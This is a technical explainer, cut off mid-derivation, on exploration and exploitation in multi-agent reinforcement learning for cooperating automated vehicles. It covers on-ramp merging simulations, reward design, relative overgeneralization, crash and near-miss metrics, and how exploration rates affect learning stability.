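# Exploration and exploitation in multi-vehicle reinforcement learning: how cooperating vehicles can explore enough, and safely

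## Learning to drive by trial and error on a shared road

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and receives a numerical score for the result. In an automated vehicle, such a program can decide when to speed up, slow down or change lane. Engineers let the vehicle try different actions, usually in a simulator, instead of writing out each decision in advance. A training algorithm then makes the actions that scored well more likely.

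A vehicle learning by trial and error may never find a better way to drive if it only repeats what has worked so far, but if it keeps trying unfamiliar manoeuvres, it drives badly and sometimes crashes. This exploration–exploitation dilemma becomes harder when several vehicles learn on the same road, because each vehicle's experiments are part of the traffic that the others learn from.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, and each affects what the others experience. On the road, the agents are usually connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which are self-driving vehicles that exchange data with other vehicles or with road infrastructure. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reviews applications to lane changes, intersections without traffic lights,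 and platoons, which are lines of vehicles that travel closely together. In most of these applications, the vehicles cooperate towards a shared goal.

### One merge, step by step

A highway on-ramp presents most of the difficulties in a small space. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, built a simulator of one that later researchers have reused. The road is 520 metres long. A merge lane begins 320 metres along it and ends 100 metres later, so a vehicle on the ramp has to find a gap before the lane runs out. CAVs and human-driven vehicles share both lanes, which is known as mixed traffic. The densest setting has four to six CAVs and three to five human-driven vehicles. The human drivers are simulated with standard models of car-following and lane-changing, with 5% random noise added, so the CAVs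 learn about human driving only from those models.

The *state* is the situation on the road at one moment, including every vehicle's position and speed. Each CAV observes only part of it, the relative positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres. Five times a second, the CAV chooses one of five *actions* (move left, move right, speed up, slow down, carry on), and a conventional controller turns that choice into steering and throttle. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into an action. An *episode* is one attempt, ending in a crash or after 100 decisions (20 seconds). Chen and colleagues trained for two million steps, roughly 20,000 episodes.

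After every action comes a *reward*, a single number. In this simulator it is a weighted sum:

$$r = 200\,r_{\text{collision}} + r_{\text{speed}} + 4\,r_{\text{headway}} + 4\,r_{\text{merge}}$$

The collision term is −1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The headway term is positive when the vehicle is more than 1.2 seconds behind the one in front and negative when it is closer. The merge term is a penalty that grows towards the end of the ramp. The weights on these terms are design choices that change how the vehicles drive. With a collision weight of 10 instead of 200, the collision rate in medium traffic was 0.1. With weights of 100 and above, it was zero, but average speed fell from 24.8 m/s at the lowest weight to 23.6 m/s at the highest weight of 10,000.

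A reward scores a single moment. The *value* $Q(s,a)$ of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the total reward a vehicle can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Chen and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward five seconds away keeps about 78% of its weight. Braking loses a mainline vehicle some speed reward now, but it can still have the higher value if it prevents a collision three seconds later.

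Some algorithms learn the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the action probabilities in the policy network directly, often using a second network, called a critic, to estimate value.

### Simple rules for exploring

A learner exploits when it takes the action it currently rates best, and explores when it tries actions with uncertain results to learn about them. Its exploration rate is a number that sets how random its choices are. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe three common ways to apply an exploration rate in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

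The most basic rule, epsilon-greedy, replaces a fixed share ε of decisions with random ones:

$$a = \begin{cases}\text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon\\ \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.1 and five decisions a second, a CAV acts at random about once every two seconds. It picks these actions without regard to danger, so it is as likely to swerve into an occupied lane as to ease off the throttle.

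Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, favours actions with higher values:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how randomly the vehicle chooses its actions. Suppose that only two actions are available, with values 2 and 1. The vehicle takes the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1, more than 99% of the time at τ = 0.2, and barely more than half the time at τ = 10. The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ.

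Policy-gradient methods usually add an entropy bonus to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J(\pi) + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $\pi$ is the policy and $H$, the entropy, measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices across actions. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and about 1.61 if it picks each of five actions equally often. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01. Hao and colleagues note the drawback that training no longer maximises reward alone. One remedy is to shrink the bonus as learning proceeds.

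None of these rules directs the vehicle towards what it does not yet know. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises most learning-based driving methods for exploring at random, which collects redundant experience and can leave the learner stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Driving is especially exposed to this problem because a useful manoeuvre can require the same action several times in a row. Making room for a merging vehicle, for example, might take one second of steady braking, which is five consecutive decisions. If braking is never the preferred action, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 selects it with probability 0.02 at each decision, so the chance of selecting it five times in a row is about three in a billion. A training run of two million steps will almost certainly not include that manoeuvre.

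### What changes when the partners learn too

When one CAV on the ramp and one on the mainline reach the merge at the same time, the outcome depends on their joint action, the combination of actions that all learning vehicles take at one moment.

| | Mainline vehicle slows | Mainline vehicle keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp vehicle merges** | Both get through, ramp vehicle first | Collision |
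| **Ramp vehicle waits** | Both hold back | Both get through, mainline vehicle first |

How good an action is for either vehicle depends on what the other does, and each has to choose with incomplete information. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the standard mathematical model of this situation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent acts on its own observations and the whole team receives one shared reward. A driver who has been easing off for two seconds and one who has just touched the brake can look identical in a single snapshot, and Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. Communication can supply some of the missing information. In the simulations in *Z-Merge* (2025), a roadside unit sent the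 vehicles information about the wider merging zone, which improved merging success, safety and traffic flow.

Each vehicle also has to learn while the other vehicles' behaviour is changing. Early in training, the mainline vehicles may rarely slow down, so the ramp vehicle learns to wait. Later they learn to slow down, and waiting becomes the wrong response even though the road is the same. Exploration makes the other vehicles' behaviour even less predictable. If eight CAVs each act at random 10% of the time, at least one of them is acting at random 57% of the time (1 minus 0.9 to the eighth power).

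The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. A vehicle that combines three speed commands with three lane commands has nine actions. Two such vehicles have 9² = 81 joint actions, and eight have 9⁸, about 43 million. Chen and colleagues' training run had two million steps, too few to try each of those 43 million once, even in a single traffic situation. There are far more policies than actions, because a policy has to specify an action for every possible history. For four agents with four actions, five possible observations and ten time steps, Amato calculates that the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. No fleet can try them all, so every practical method relies on some shortcut.

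### How algorithms train a team

An early design choice is whose driving counts towards each vehicle's reward. If every vehicle receives the fleet's average, one that drove well may score badly because of a crash far behind it, which makes it hard to tell which actions deserved credit. Chen and colleagues compared a fleet-wide average with a local one, taken over each vehicle and its neighbours. Both worked in light and medium traffic, although vehicles learned faster with the local reward. In dense traffic, vehicles trained with the fleet-wide reward failed at the task.

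In independent learning, the simplest family of algorithms, each vehicle runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This is easy to build and sometimes works well. However, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX* that independent Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration, because the partners keep changing. The values it learns are also averages over whatever the partners did during training, including their random actions. This can produce relative overgeneralization, in which vehicles settle on a poor joint action because each vehicle's part in the good one scores badly whenever its partners do not match it. Vehicles can fail to coordinate even when their values are accurate. If "ramp first" and "mainline first" are equally good, each vehicle may rate its own two actions as equal, and the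 pair may then choose actions that belong to different plans.

Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of the simulator, where the algorithm has access to everything during training, including every vehicle's observations and actions. Once trained, each vehicle acts on its own observations alone. Typically, a central critic uses the extra information to evaluate the vehicles' joint behaviour, and engineers discard the critic when training ends. Amato describes this as the most common approach but cautions against assuming that it is always the best. Under mild assumptions, central and independent critics are equivalent in theory, and they often perform similarly in experiments. Amato also warns that the widespread shortcut of giving a critic the true state but not the vehicles' histories can produce wrong values, because it ignores the uncertainty under which the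 vehicles have to act.

Value decomposition is a version of centralised training for methods that learn values. In QMIX, the best-known example, each vehicle has its own value function $Q_i$, and a mixing network combines them into one team value $Q_{tot}$ under a single restriction:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every vehicle } i$$

Raising one vehicle's value can never lower the team's, so each vehicle can pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices maximise the team value without a search through 43 million combinations. This constraint also means, as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, that QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time step. The merge in the table is such a task. The ramp vehicle should merge if the mainline vehicle slows and wait if it keeps its speed,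 but QMIX has to rank the two actions the same way in both cases. Frequent decisions probably reduce the problem on a real ramp, since the ramp vehicle can observe the other one slowing and respond a fifth of a second later.

Multi-agent PPO extends proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, to teams. Its main idea is to limit how far a policy moves in one update. For each action the algorithm maximises

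$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, $A$ is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected, and $c$ is a small number. With $c$ = 0.2, there is nothing further to gain from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Smaller steps also mean that partners face a target that moves more slowly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested the method on four cooperative game benchmarks and found it competitive, with little tuning, with methods that reuse old experience. Exploration comes from the policy itself, which draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, usually with an entropy bonus to keep them from narrowing too early.

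### Three problems called instability

Researchers use the word "instability" for problems that have different causes and different cures.

Learning instability occurs during training, when policies keep changing or cycling instead of settling, or differ widely between runs. Engineers look for it in learning curves and in the spread of results across random seeds, the numbers that start each run's sequence of random draws.

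In unstable traffic, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes slightly harder, and so on until vehicles a few hundred metres back stop. A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. A policy can converge in training and still make vehicles drive in a way that amplifies these disturbances.

In a standoff, vehicles avoid a collision but block one another, and none of them acts to resolve it. This is the lower left cell of the table, repeated at every decision. Chen and colleagues included the merge penalty in their reward to prevent it:

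$$r_{\text{merge}} = -e^{-(x-L)^2/10L}$$

where $x$ is the distance travelled along the ramp and $L$ is its length, 100 metres. Halfway along, the penalty is only 0.08. At the end it reaches 1, which the weight of 4 turns into a loss of 4 points per decision, or 20 per second. Discounting aside, ten seconds at the end of the ramp would cost a vehicle as much as a crash. A designer who raises this penalty to cure standoffs should therefore check whether the vehicles have started to force their way in.

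### Measuring safety, during training and after it

Exploration creates hazards during training, and the finished policy may create others. Chen and colleagues note that a standard policy network gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so training will sometimes sample them. A crash in a simulator wastes computing time and ends the episode, but a crash on a public road could kill someone. Crashes during training don't necessarily predict how safe the finished policy will be. A fleet can crash thousands of times in simulation and end with a safe policy, while a fleet trained under close protection may never have learned how to drive without it. A reported crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes and whether any protection was active.

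Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, test policies after training on a similar ramp. Their crash rate is the share of episodes with any collision. Their success rate is the share in which no vehicle collides and every vehicle that started on the ramp completes its merge. The two rates can total less than 100%, because some episodes have no collision but leave a ramp vehicle unmerged. The table below adds the share of these episodes for multi-agent PPO and for CARGO, which builds on it by estimating which vehicle's actions created a risk and correcting that vehicle's policy.

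| Traffic | Method | Success | Crash | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | Multi-agent PPO | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| | CARGO | 88.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Medium density | Multi-agent PPO | 48.3% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| | CARGO | 50.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| High density | Multi-agent PPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 76.7% |
| | CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |

In medium traffic, CARGO cut crashes by more than ten percentage points, but success rose by only about two. Most of the drop in crashes was matched by a rise in unfinished merges, which a team that looked only at crashes would miss. Some of those episodes may be standoffs and others may have run out of time, but the rates alone don't distinguish the two. Crash rates per episode are also hard to compare between studies, since a longer episode or a busier road offers more chances to collide.

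Collisions are rare events in a good policy, so researchers also count near misses. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one vehicle behind another in the same lane:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap between the vehicles}}{\text{speed at which the gap is closing}}$$

A 20-metre gap that closes at 5 m/s gives a time to collision (TTC) of four seconds. Teng and colleagues record the lowest TTC in each episode and average it over episodes. For CARGO, that average fell from 3.7 seconds in light traffic to 1.9 in dense traffic. TTC misses the danger when a vehicle is two metres behind another at exactly the same speed, because it has no finite value there, although the slightest braking ahead would cause a crash. Headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, covers that case.

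### The order of the work

A team training cooperating vehicles first chooses the roads, the amount of traffic and the kinds of drivers that the vehicles will encounter in practice. It then chooses how the vehicles will explore, including whether they will do so separately or in a coordinated way. Next it decides what to forbid, either by blocking dangerous actions one at a time or by limiting the harm expected over a whole training run. Finally, it tests the vehicles with exploration switched off, in traffic they have not met before. Each decision limits the ones after it, since however the vehicles explore, they cannot learn to handle a situation that the practice setting never produces.

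## How too little exploration leaves a fleet with a poor or dangerous habit

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, write that insufficient exploration makes a system of cooperating vehicles unstable and may create safety hazards. They make this claim at the end of their literature review without citing a study, and they don't say whether they mean that learning never settles or that traffic amplifies small disturbances. Their experiments compare complete algorithms that differ in much more than the amount of exploration. Elsewhere, they attribute one variant's poor results to excessive exploration.

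Han and colleagues therefore assume this claim and do not test it separately. There are still good reasons to take it seriously. Vehicles can settle on an overcautious joint action because the better one looked bad in training, and they can reach the road with no experience of the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### A merging game

Two vehicles meet at a ramp, and each picks one of three actions without seeing what the other picks. Action A follows the plan "ramp vehicle first", in which the ramp vehicle goes and the mainline vehicle makes room. Action B follows the plan "mainline vehicle first". Action C is to slow down and commit to neither plan. Both vehicles receive the same payoff.

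| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (ramp first)** | 10 | −50 | 2 |
| **B (mainline first)** | −50 | 10 | 2 |
| **C (slow down)** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both vehicles to follow the same plan. For simplicity, the game deducts 50 points whenever they follow different plans, even though in one of the two possible mismatches both vehicles would give way.

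At the start of training each vehicle acts at random, so its partner picks each action a third of the time. The average payoffs are:

$$V(A) = V(B) = \frac{10 - 50 + 2}{3} \approx -12.7, \qquad V(C) = 2$$

Both vehicles learn C, and the pair collects 2 points per merge when it could have had 10. This is called relative overgeneralization. Both vehicles' estimates are correct, since A is a bad choice beside a partner that acts at random. If the outcome in which both give way, which is harmless, paid 2 instead of −50, each vehicle would rate giving way at 4.7 and going first at −12.7. Both would at first learn to give way, resulting in a standoff.

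Now suppose that both vehicles have settled on C but still pick an action uniformly at random with probability $e$. The partner then picks A with probability $e/3$, B with probability $e/3$, and C the rest of the time:

$$V(A) = \frac{e}{3}(10) + \frac{e}{3}(-50) + \left(1 - \frac{2e}{3}\right)(2) = 2 - \frac{44e}{3}$$

The chance that both try A at the same merge is $(e/3)^2$.

| Exploration rate $e$ | Value of A | Value of C | Both try A | Plans clash |
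|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 2 | 1 merge in 90,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 2 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.3 | −2.40 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 | −12.67 | 2 | 1 in 9 | 2 in 9 |

At low exploration rates, the vehicles almost never discover how much reward A can give. At higher rates they discover it more often, but they also clash more, and A looks worse on average. No value of $e$ makes A look better than C. With a clash penalty of $d$ instead of 50, the advantage of A over C is $(e/3)(6-d)$, which is positive only if $d$ is below 6, whatever the exploration rate. An engineer who raises the crash penalty to make vehicles safer therefore also makes the cooperative manoeuvre less attractive to vehicles that learn independently.

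Coordinating the vehicles' exploration would help. Suppose both vehicles explore on the same 10% of merges and use a shared random number to pick the same random action. They then try A together once in 30 merges instead of once in 900, although each vehicle takes as many random actions as before. Their exploratory actions never clash, so A always gives a reward of 10 in those trials. It would also help if the partner favored A more strongly over B. A gives a higher average reward than C once the partner picks A more than 6.5 times as often as B, so even a rough convention about who goes first can be enough.

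An equilibrium is a joint action from which no vehicle gains by changing its own action alone. The merging game has three equilibria, which are both A, both B and both C. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an equilibrium *shadowed* when an agent that departs from it alone can end up with less than the worst result of departing alone from some other equilibrium. The good plan, "both A", is shadowed by "both C", because a vehicle that abandons A alone can get −50, while one that abandons C alone still gets 2. Drawing on earlier work, Palmer and colleagues warn that in such games a higher overall rate of exploration can push agents towards the poorer equilibrium, because exploration brings penalties.

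Vehicles that know both good plans may still choose different ones. If two vehicles in this game each tossed a coin between A and B, they would clash half the time and average −20. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate failure. It distinguishes relative overgeneralization during training, when an agent misjudges what its partners would ideally do, from relative overgeneralization during execution, when the team would score higher if each agent knew the others' actions.

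### Experiments on overcautious learners

The same problem occurs when agents move through space. Sheng and colleagues describe a task in which two simulated particles must reach a landmark at the same moment. While the agents steering them still explore at random, one particle can easily arrive alone, and the team is penalized. Agents trained with many methods then learn to avoid the landmark. Sheng and colleagues explain this as overfitting to their partners' exploration. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to agents that adapt too cautiously to noisy or badly matched partners.

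*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the penalty for a failed attempt matters. It begins with a payoff game in which two agents earn 3 if both pick A, lose 6 if only one does, and otherwise get nothing. A is worth picking only if the partner picks it at least two times in five. When the agents explore three actions uniformly, the partner picks A one time in three, just under that threshold, so A has a lower expected payoff than the other actions.

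In Zhu and colleagues' navigation task, two discs had to enter a target zone together, and the team received a penalty at each moment when only one was inside. They trained three kinds of learner, each with eight random seeds, first with a penalty of 0.2 and then with 0.5. One learned independently with no correction. Another used hysteretic learning, which gives less weight to outcomes that are worse than expected than to those that are better. The third, their own MaxMax Q-learning, updates values as if the best plausible next situation will follow, which amounts to assuming that the partner does its part. The table gives the average score per episode with 95% confidence intervals; scores closer to zero are better.

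| Learner | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −30.9 ± 12.8 | −60.3 ± 0.1 |
| Hysteretic | −19.1 ± 1.6 | −50.1 ± 13.2 |
| MaxMax | −15.7 ± 1.8 | −18.0 ± 2.2 |

The independent learners' results varied widely between runs with the smaller penalty. With the larger one, the learners got stuck outside the zone, and the very narrow interval suggests that all eight runs ended the same way. Part of any drop must come from the penalty itself, since a solo entry is now penalized more heavily, but that part is probably small because MaxMax learners faced the same penalty and lost only about two points.

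*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that these learners simply had too little data. Its Penalty Game resembles the merging game but has six agents, each with three actions. The team scores 6 if all six agents pick the first action or all six pick the third, and 3 if they all pick the safe second action. If some agents pick the first action and others pick the third, the team scores −6, unless some agents also pick the second, in which case it scores 0.

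Castellini and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, so each of the 729 possible joint actions came up about 137 times. Independent learners nevertheless preferred the safe action in all ten repetitions and gave up 3 of the 6 available points. They did so because, with five partners acting at random, the first action scores −0.74 on average and the safe action 0.01. A single network with a separate output for each joint action did better, losing 0.9 points on average, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. The experiment has no sequence of decisions and the agents cannot adapt to one another, but it shows that ample random sampling is not enough for a learner that averages over its partners' actions to find the best joint action.

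Palmer and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can see each other. They built a grid world in which two firefighters each collect one piece of equipment and then fight a fire together. Two explosive devices give the best result, an explosive device with a fire extinguisher gives the worst, and fire blankets are safe but weak. The firefighters choose their equipment in a shared area in one layout, where each can watch the other, and out of each other's sight in the second. Palmer and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times in each layout, for 5,000 episodes per run. They gave lenient learners, which ignore bad results only at first, another 5,000 episodes.

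Hysteretic learners that gave bad surprises 70% or 90% of full weight found the best combination in many runs when they could watch each other, but in only two runs when they could not. Lenient learners and the more optimistic hysteretic learners, however, sometimes succeeded more often out of sight. The results are moderately encouraging for merging, because vehicles on a real ramp can usually see each other. A real merge is closest to the game when an obstacle hides the vehicles from each other or when they commit too late to adjust.

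An agent that watches its partner during training may still fail to adapt to a new one. Palmer and colleagues saw leader–follower pairs emerge, in which one agent waited to see what the other collected. When they re-paired agents that had trained separately, only half of the followers switched to match a leader with a different habit.

Optimism about partners also has a drawback. With predictable rewards, hysteretic learners that gave bad surprises half the weight of good ones mostly overcame the trap, while those that gave them 90% drifted to the fire blankets. With random rewards, the half-weight learners were more often misled into poorer choices, because they could not tell an unlucky result from a partner's mistake. A vehicle in the merging game would need far more optimism. For A to overtake C, it would have to give bad surprises less than about 15% of the weight of good ones (8/52,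 from the gaps between 2 and the payoffs of 10 and −50), which would mean discounting most of the evidence from its crashes.

A broad search of the joint actions can work better. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) tests two agents in a game with two reward peaks, where the reward rises towards the lower peak over almost the whole range of actions. MADDPG, a policy-gradient method with a central critic, never reached the higher peak in 50 runs, while multiagent soft Q-learning reached it 72% of the time. In the soft Q-learning method, each agent learned a distribution over joint actions and carried out its own part. The entropy weight stayed at 1 for the first 100 training epochs and then fell to 0.001 within 15, so the agents searched widely before settling on a joint action. The two methods also learn differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain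 came from the entropy schedule.

### Situations the vehicles have never visited

Overcaution usually wastes time. A different problem arises in situations that training never covered, because a neural network returns a value for any situation, including one that no vehicle has been in. Suppose a fleet has always kept two seconds of headway, and holding its speed has scored well every time. If another driver cuts in eight metres ahead, the network may still give holding speed a high value, because nothing in its training has lowered that value.

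Such errors spread, because learners build values out of other values. A Q-learning update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. A wrong value for the next situation becomes a wrong value for the present one, and the maximum favours whichever action the network overrates. As long as the vehicle keeps visiting a situation, it will sooner or later take the overrated action, see the poor result and lower the value. An underrated action has no such correction. A vehicle that rarely explores rarely tries it, so the low value can persist indefinitely. In a situation that the vehicle never visits at all, errors in both directions survive training.

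*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) states that no learned driving policy can guarantee collision-free driving, because training will always miss some very rare events. More random actions fill only some of these gaps, because a vehicle can explore only from the situations it reaches. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (2020), a full lap took about 2,000 steps, but early in training the car's highly variable actions ended each attempt after 30 to 40. If every attempt had begun at the same point, this early experience would have covered at most 2% of the track. The paper warns that fixed starting conditions often make learning fail, and the starting speed in its experiments varied between 30 and 90 km/h.

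In a fleet, each vehicle's habits also limit what the others experience. Once every vehicle slows down at merges, none encounters another that keeps its speed. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which a driving policy trained among rule-based vehicles was prone to overfit to their specific behaviour. A fleet can therefore look well coordinated when its vehicles interact only with each other, yet have no sound response to a human driver who accelerates into the gap.

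A vehicle gets less practice with near misses as it improves. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 decisions, a training run of two million decisions contains about 200. These are spread over different speeds, gaps and lanes, so the vehicle sees only a handful of any one kind, and it may have crashed in most of the early ones. A fleet that quickly settles on keeping wide gaps will see even fewer. It may have a low crash rate because it seldom gets into danger, without having learned how to recover.

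Learners can also lose past experience. Many algorithms train on a memory of past decisions and discard the oldest as new ones arrive. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* used a memory of 2,000 samples. If that memory drops its oldest entries first, a near miss is lost 2,000 decisions later. Palmer and colleagues note that networks can forget one task while learning another, and they kept a separate memory for each type of equipment so that less common choices would not disappear.

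*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance* (2024) deliberately devotes a significant portion of training to collision scenarios. During exploration, the vehicles in front and behind vary their speeds at random, and those behind also brake at random. The learning car has to find accelerations that avoid hitting any of them. Later, the car mostly follows its learned policy, with some random noise added. The noise shrinks to 0.9995 of its previous size with each reduction, so it halves after about 1,400 reductions.

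The rule for what happens after a collision also affects what the vehicles practise. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) compares several options in a simulator where every vehicle learns. If the simulator ignores collisions and lets vehicles drive on, they experience a wider range of situations, but many of these are useless for driving, and the learned values can become too pessimistic. If the simulator removes vehicles as soon as they collide, they can reach their goals only by driving safely, but at first they have to do so by accident. According to the paper, such accidental successes are inevitable on small maps if the entropy bonus is large enough. Removal also prevents vehicles from experiencing what follows a collision, such as a blocked lane with traffic approaching from behind.

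### Driving tests that vary the amount of exploration

A direct test of the claim by Han and colleagues would vary the amount of exploration and hold everything else fixed. Only a few driving experiments come close to this, and each of them trains a single car.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Decision-Making Strategies*, compared two epsilon-greedy schedules for a car learning to overtake on a two-lane highway. One kept ε at 0.1, and the other started at 0.1 and multiplied ε by 0.99 at each time step. With the fixed rate, the car did not learn to avoid collisions within the 200 training episodes of 1,000 steps, while the decaying rate sped up learning.

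Although this result appears to favour less exploration, some of the collisions under the fixed rate may have come directly from random actions. A fixed rate of 0.1 produces about 100 random actions in a full episode, while the decaying rate produces about 10, or about 10 in the entire run if the count never restarts. Liu and colleagues attribute some late collisions to the epsilon-greedy rule. Their algorithm, Sarsa, also includes future random actions in the values it learns, so a car with a fixed rate learns to drive in a way that allows for its own continuing random actions. They also multiplied rewards by 0.2 for each step of delay, so a crash three steps ahead had less than 1% of its full weight, and a car with so little foresight is a poor guide to how much exploration other learners need.

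Zangirolami and Borrotti (2023), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, tested seven exploration rules on one car in a simulated neighbourhood. The car drove at constant speed and chose among five steering angles from camera images. Its reward was highest in the centre of the road, and a collision ended the episode. They tested each rule at one setting, in two training runs of a million steps with different memory sizes.

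The rules that drew exploratory actions from a softmax reached much higher rewards by the end of training than the versions of epsilon-greedy. The most informative comparison is between constant epsilon-greedy and a rule called Max-Boltzmann, which both explored on 5% of decisions. When exploring, epsilon-greedy picked any steering angle with equal probability, while Max-Boltzmann was more likely to pick angles with higher values. Max-Boltzmann did far better. This suggests that which actions a car tries can matter more than how many it tries, although the two are hard to separate because a softmax draw will often repeat the action the car would have taken anyway. Zangirolami and Borrotti caution that the training results may mislead, because the rewards were earned with exploration switched on and uniformly random steering lowers them directly.

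The best support for more exploration comes from *SoftCTRL* (2024), which combines an entropy bonus with a penalty that holds the policy close to one learned from human driving. The researchers fixed the penalty's weight at 0.5, varied the entropy weight, and checked each policy on validation scenarios. Higher entropy weights reduced both the number of failures and the rate of uncomfortable driving. This is close to a direct test of whether too little exploration leads to poor or dangerous driving, but a policy held near human driving explores around behaviour that is already sensible. The same entropy weight could have a very different effect on a fleet that starts from random actions.

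A car can also learn to drive well when it explores a smaller set of actions. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a safety supervisor blocked actions that it predicted would make a learning car collide. The protected car had no collisions during training, while an unprotected one crashed in 8.6% of epochs. Both reached almost the same reward by around the 800th epoch, and the unprotected car did slightly worse in the final evaluation. The protected car evidently didn't need to try the blocked actions to learn a good policy. This result does not apply to a supervisor that also blocks useful manoeuvres, such as a merge into a tight gap.

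Ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a system, offer only indirect evidence. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its system explored less efficiently without either the module that reasons about other drivers or the one that adjusts how far ahead it plans. In the last 200 of 2,000 training episodes, the complete system crashed in 6.0% of episodes, and removing both modules raised that by 7.5%, presumably percentage points. These modules also change how the car predicts traffic and plans its response, so the extra crashes may not come from weaker exploration.

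The literature appears to lack a test of this kind with several learning vehicles, and the single-car results are a weak substitute because a lone car's exploration does not make the drivers around it more random. In the merging game, a higher exploration rate made the other drivers more random too, which lowered the value of the better manoeuvre. A fleet experiment would need to train the same vehicles with the same algorithm and reward at several exploration rates, once with independent trials and once with shared ones, and compare the finished policies with exploration switched off.

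## When learning vehicles fail to settle

Han and colleagues claim that too little exploration makes cooperating vehicles unstable. Mathematicians have proved a closely related result in game theory. If every learner in a group explores enough, they all settle into fixed strategies, wherever they started. The theorem is about instability in learning, not waves of braking in traffic. It can also require far more exploration than any vehicle could use on a road.

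### Learners that respond to one another

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, study a stripped-down model in which agents play the same game over and over. It has no road and no future to plan for, only a table of payoffs for each pair of agents that affect one another. Agent $k$ keeps a value for each action $i$, which is a running average of that action's payoff:

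$$Q_{ki}(t+1) = (1-\alpha_k)\,Q_{ki}(t) + \alpha_k\, r_{ki}(t)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the learning rate and $r_{ki}$ is the average payoff of action $i$, given how the other agents currently choose. The agent then draws its action by the softmax rule, with a temperature $T_k$ as its exploration rate. In this model, agents learn from the exact average payoff of every action, including those they did not take, which makes learning easier.

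When learning settles, the values stop changing and equal the payoffs. The agents have then reached a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each agent's choice probabilities are the softmax response to everyone else's:

$$\bar{x}_{ki} = \frac{e^{r_{ki}(\bar{x}_{-k})/T_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_{kj}(\bar{x}_{-k})/T_k}}$$

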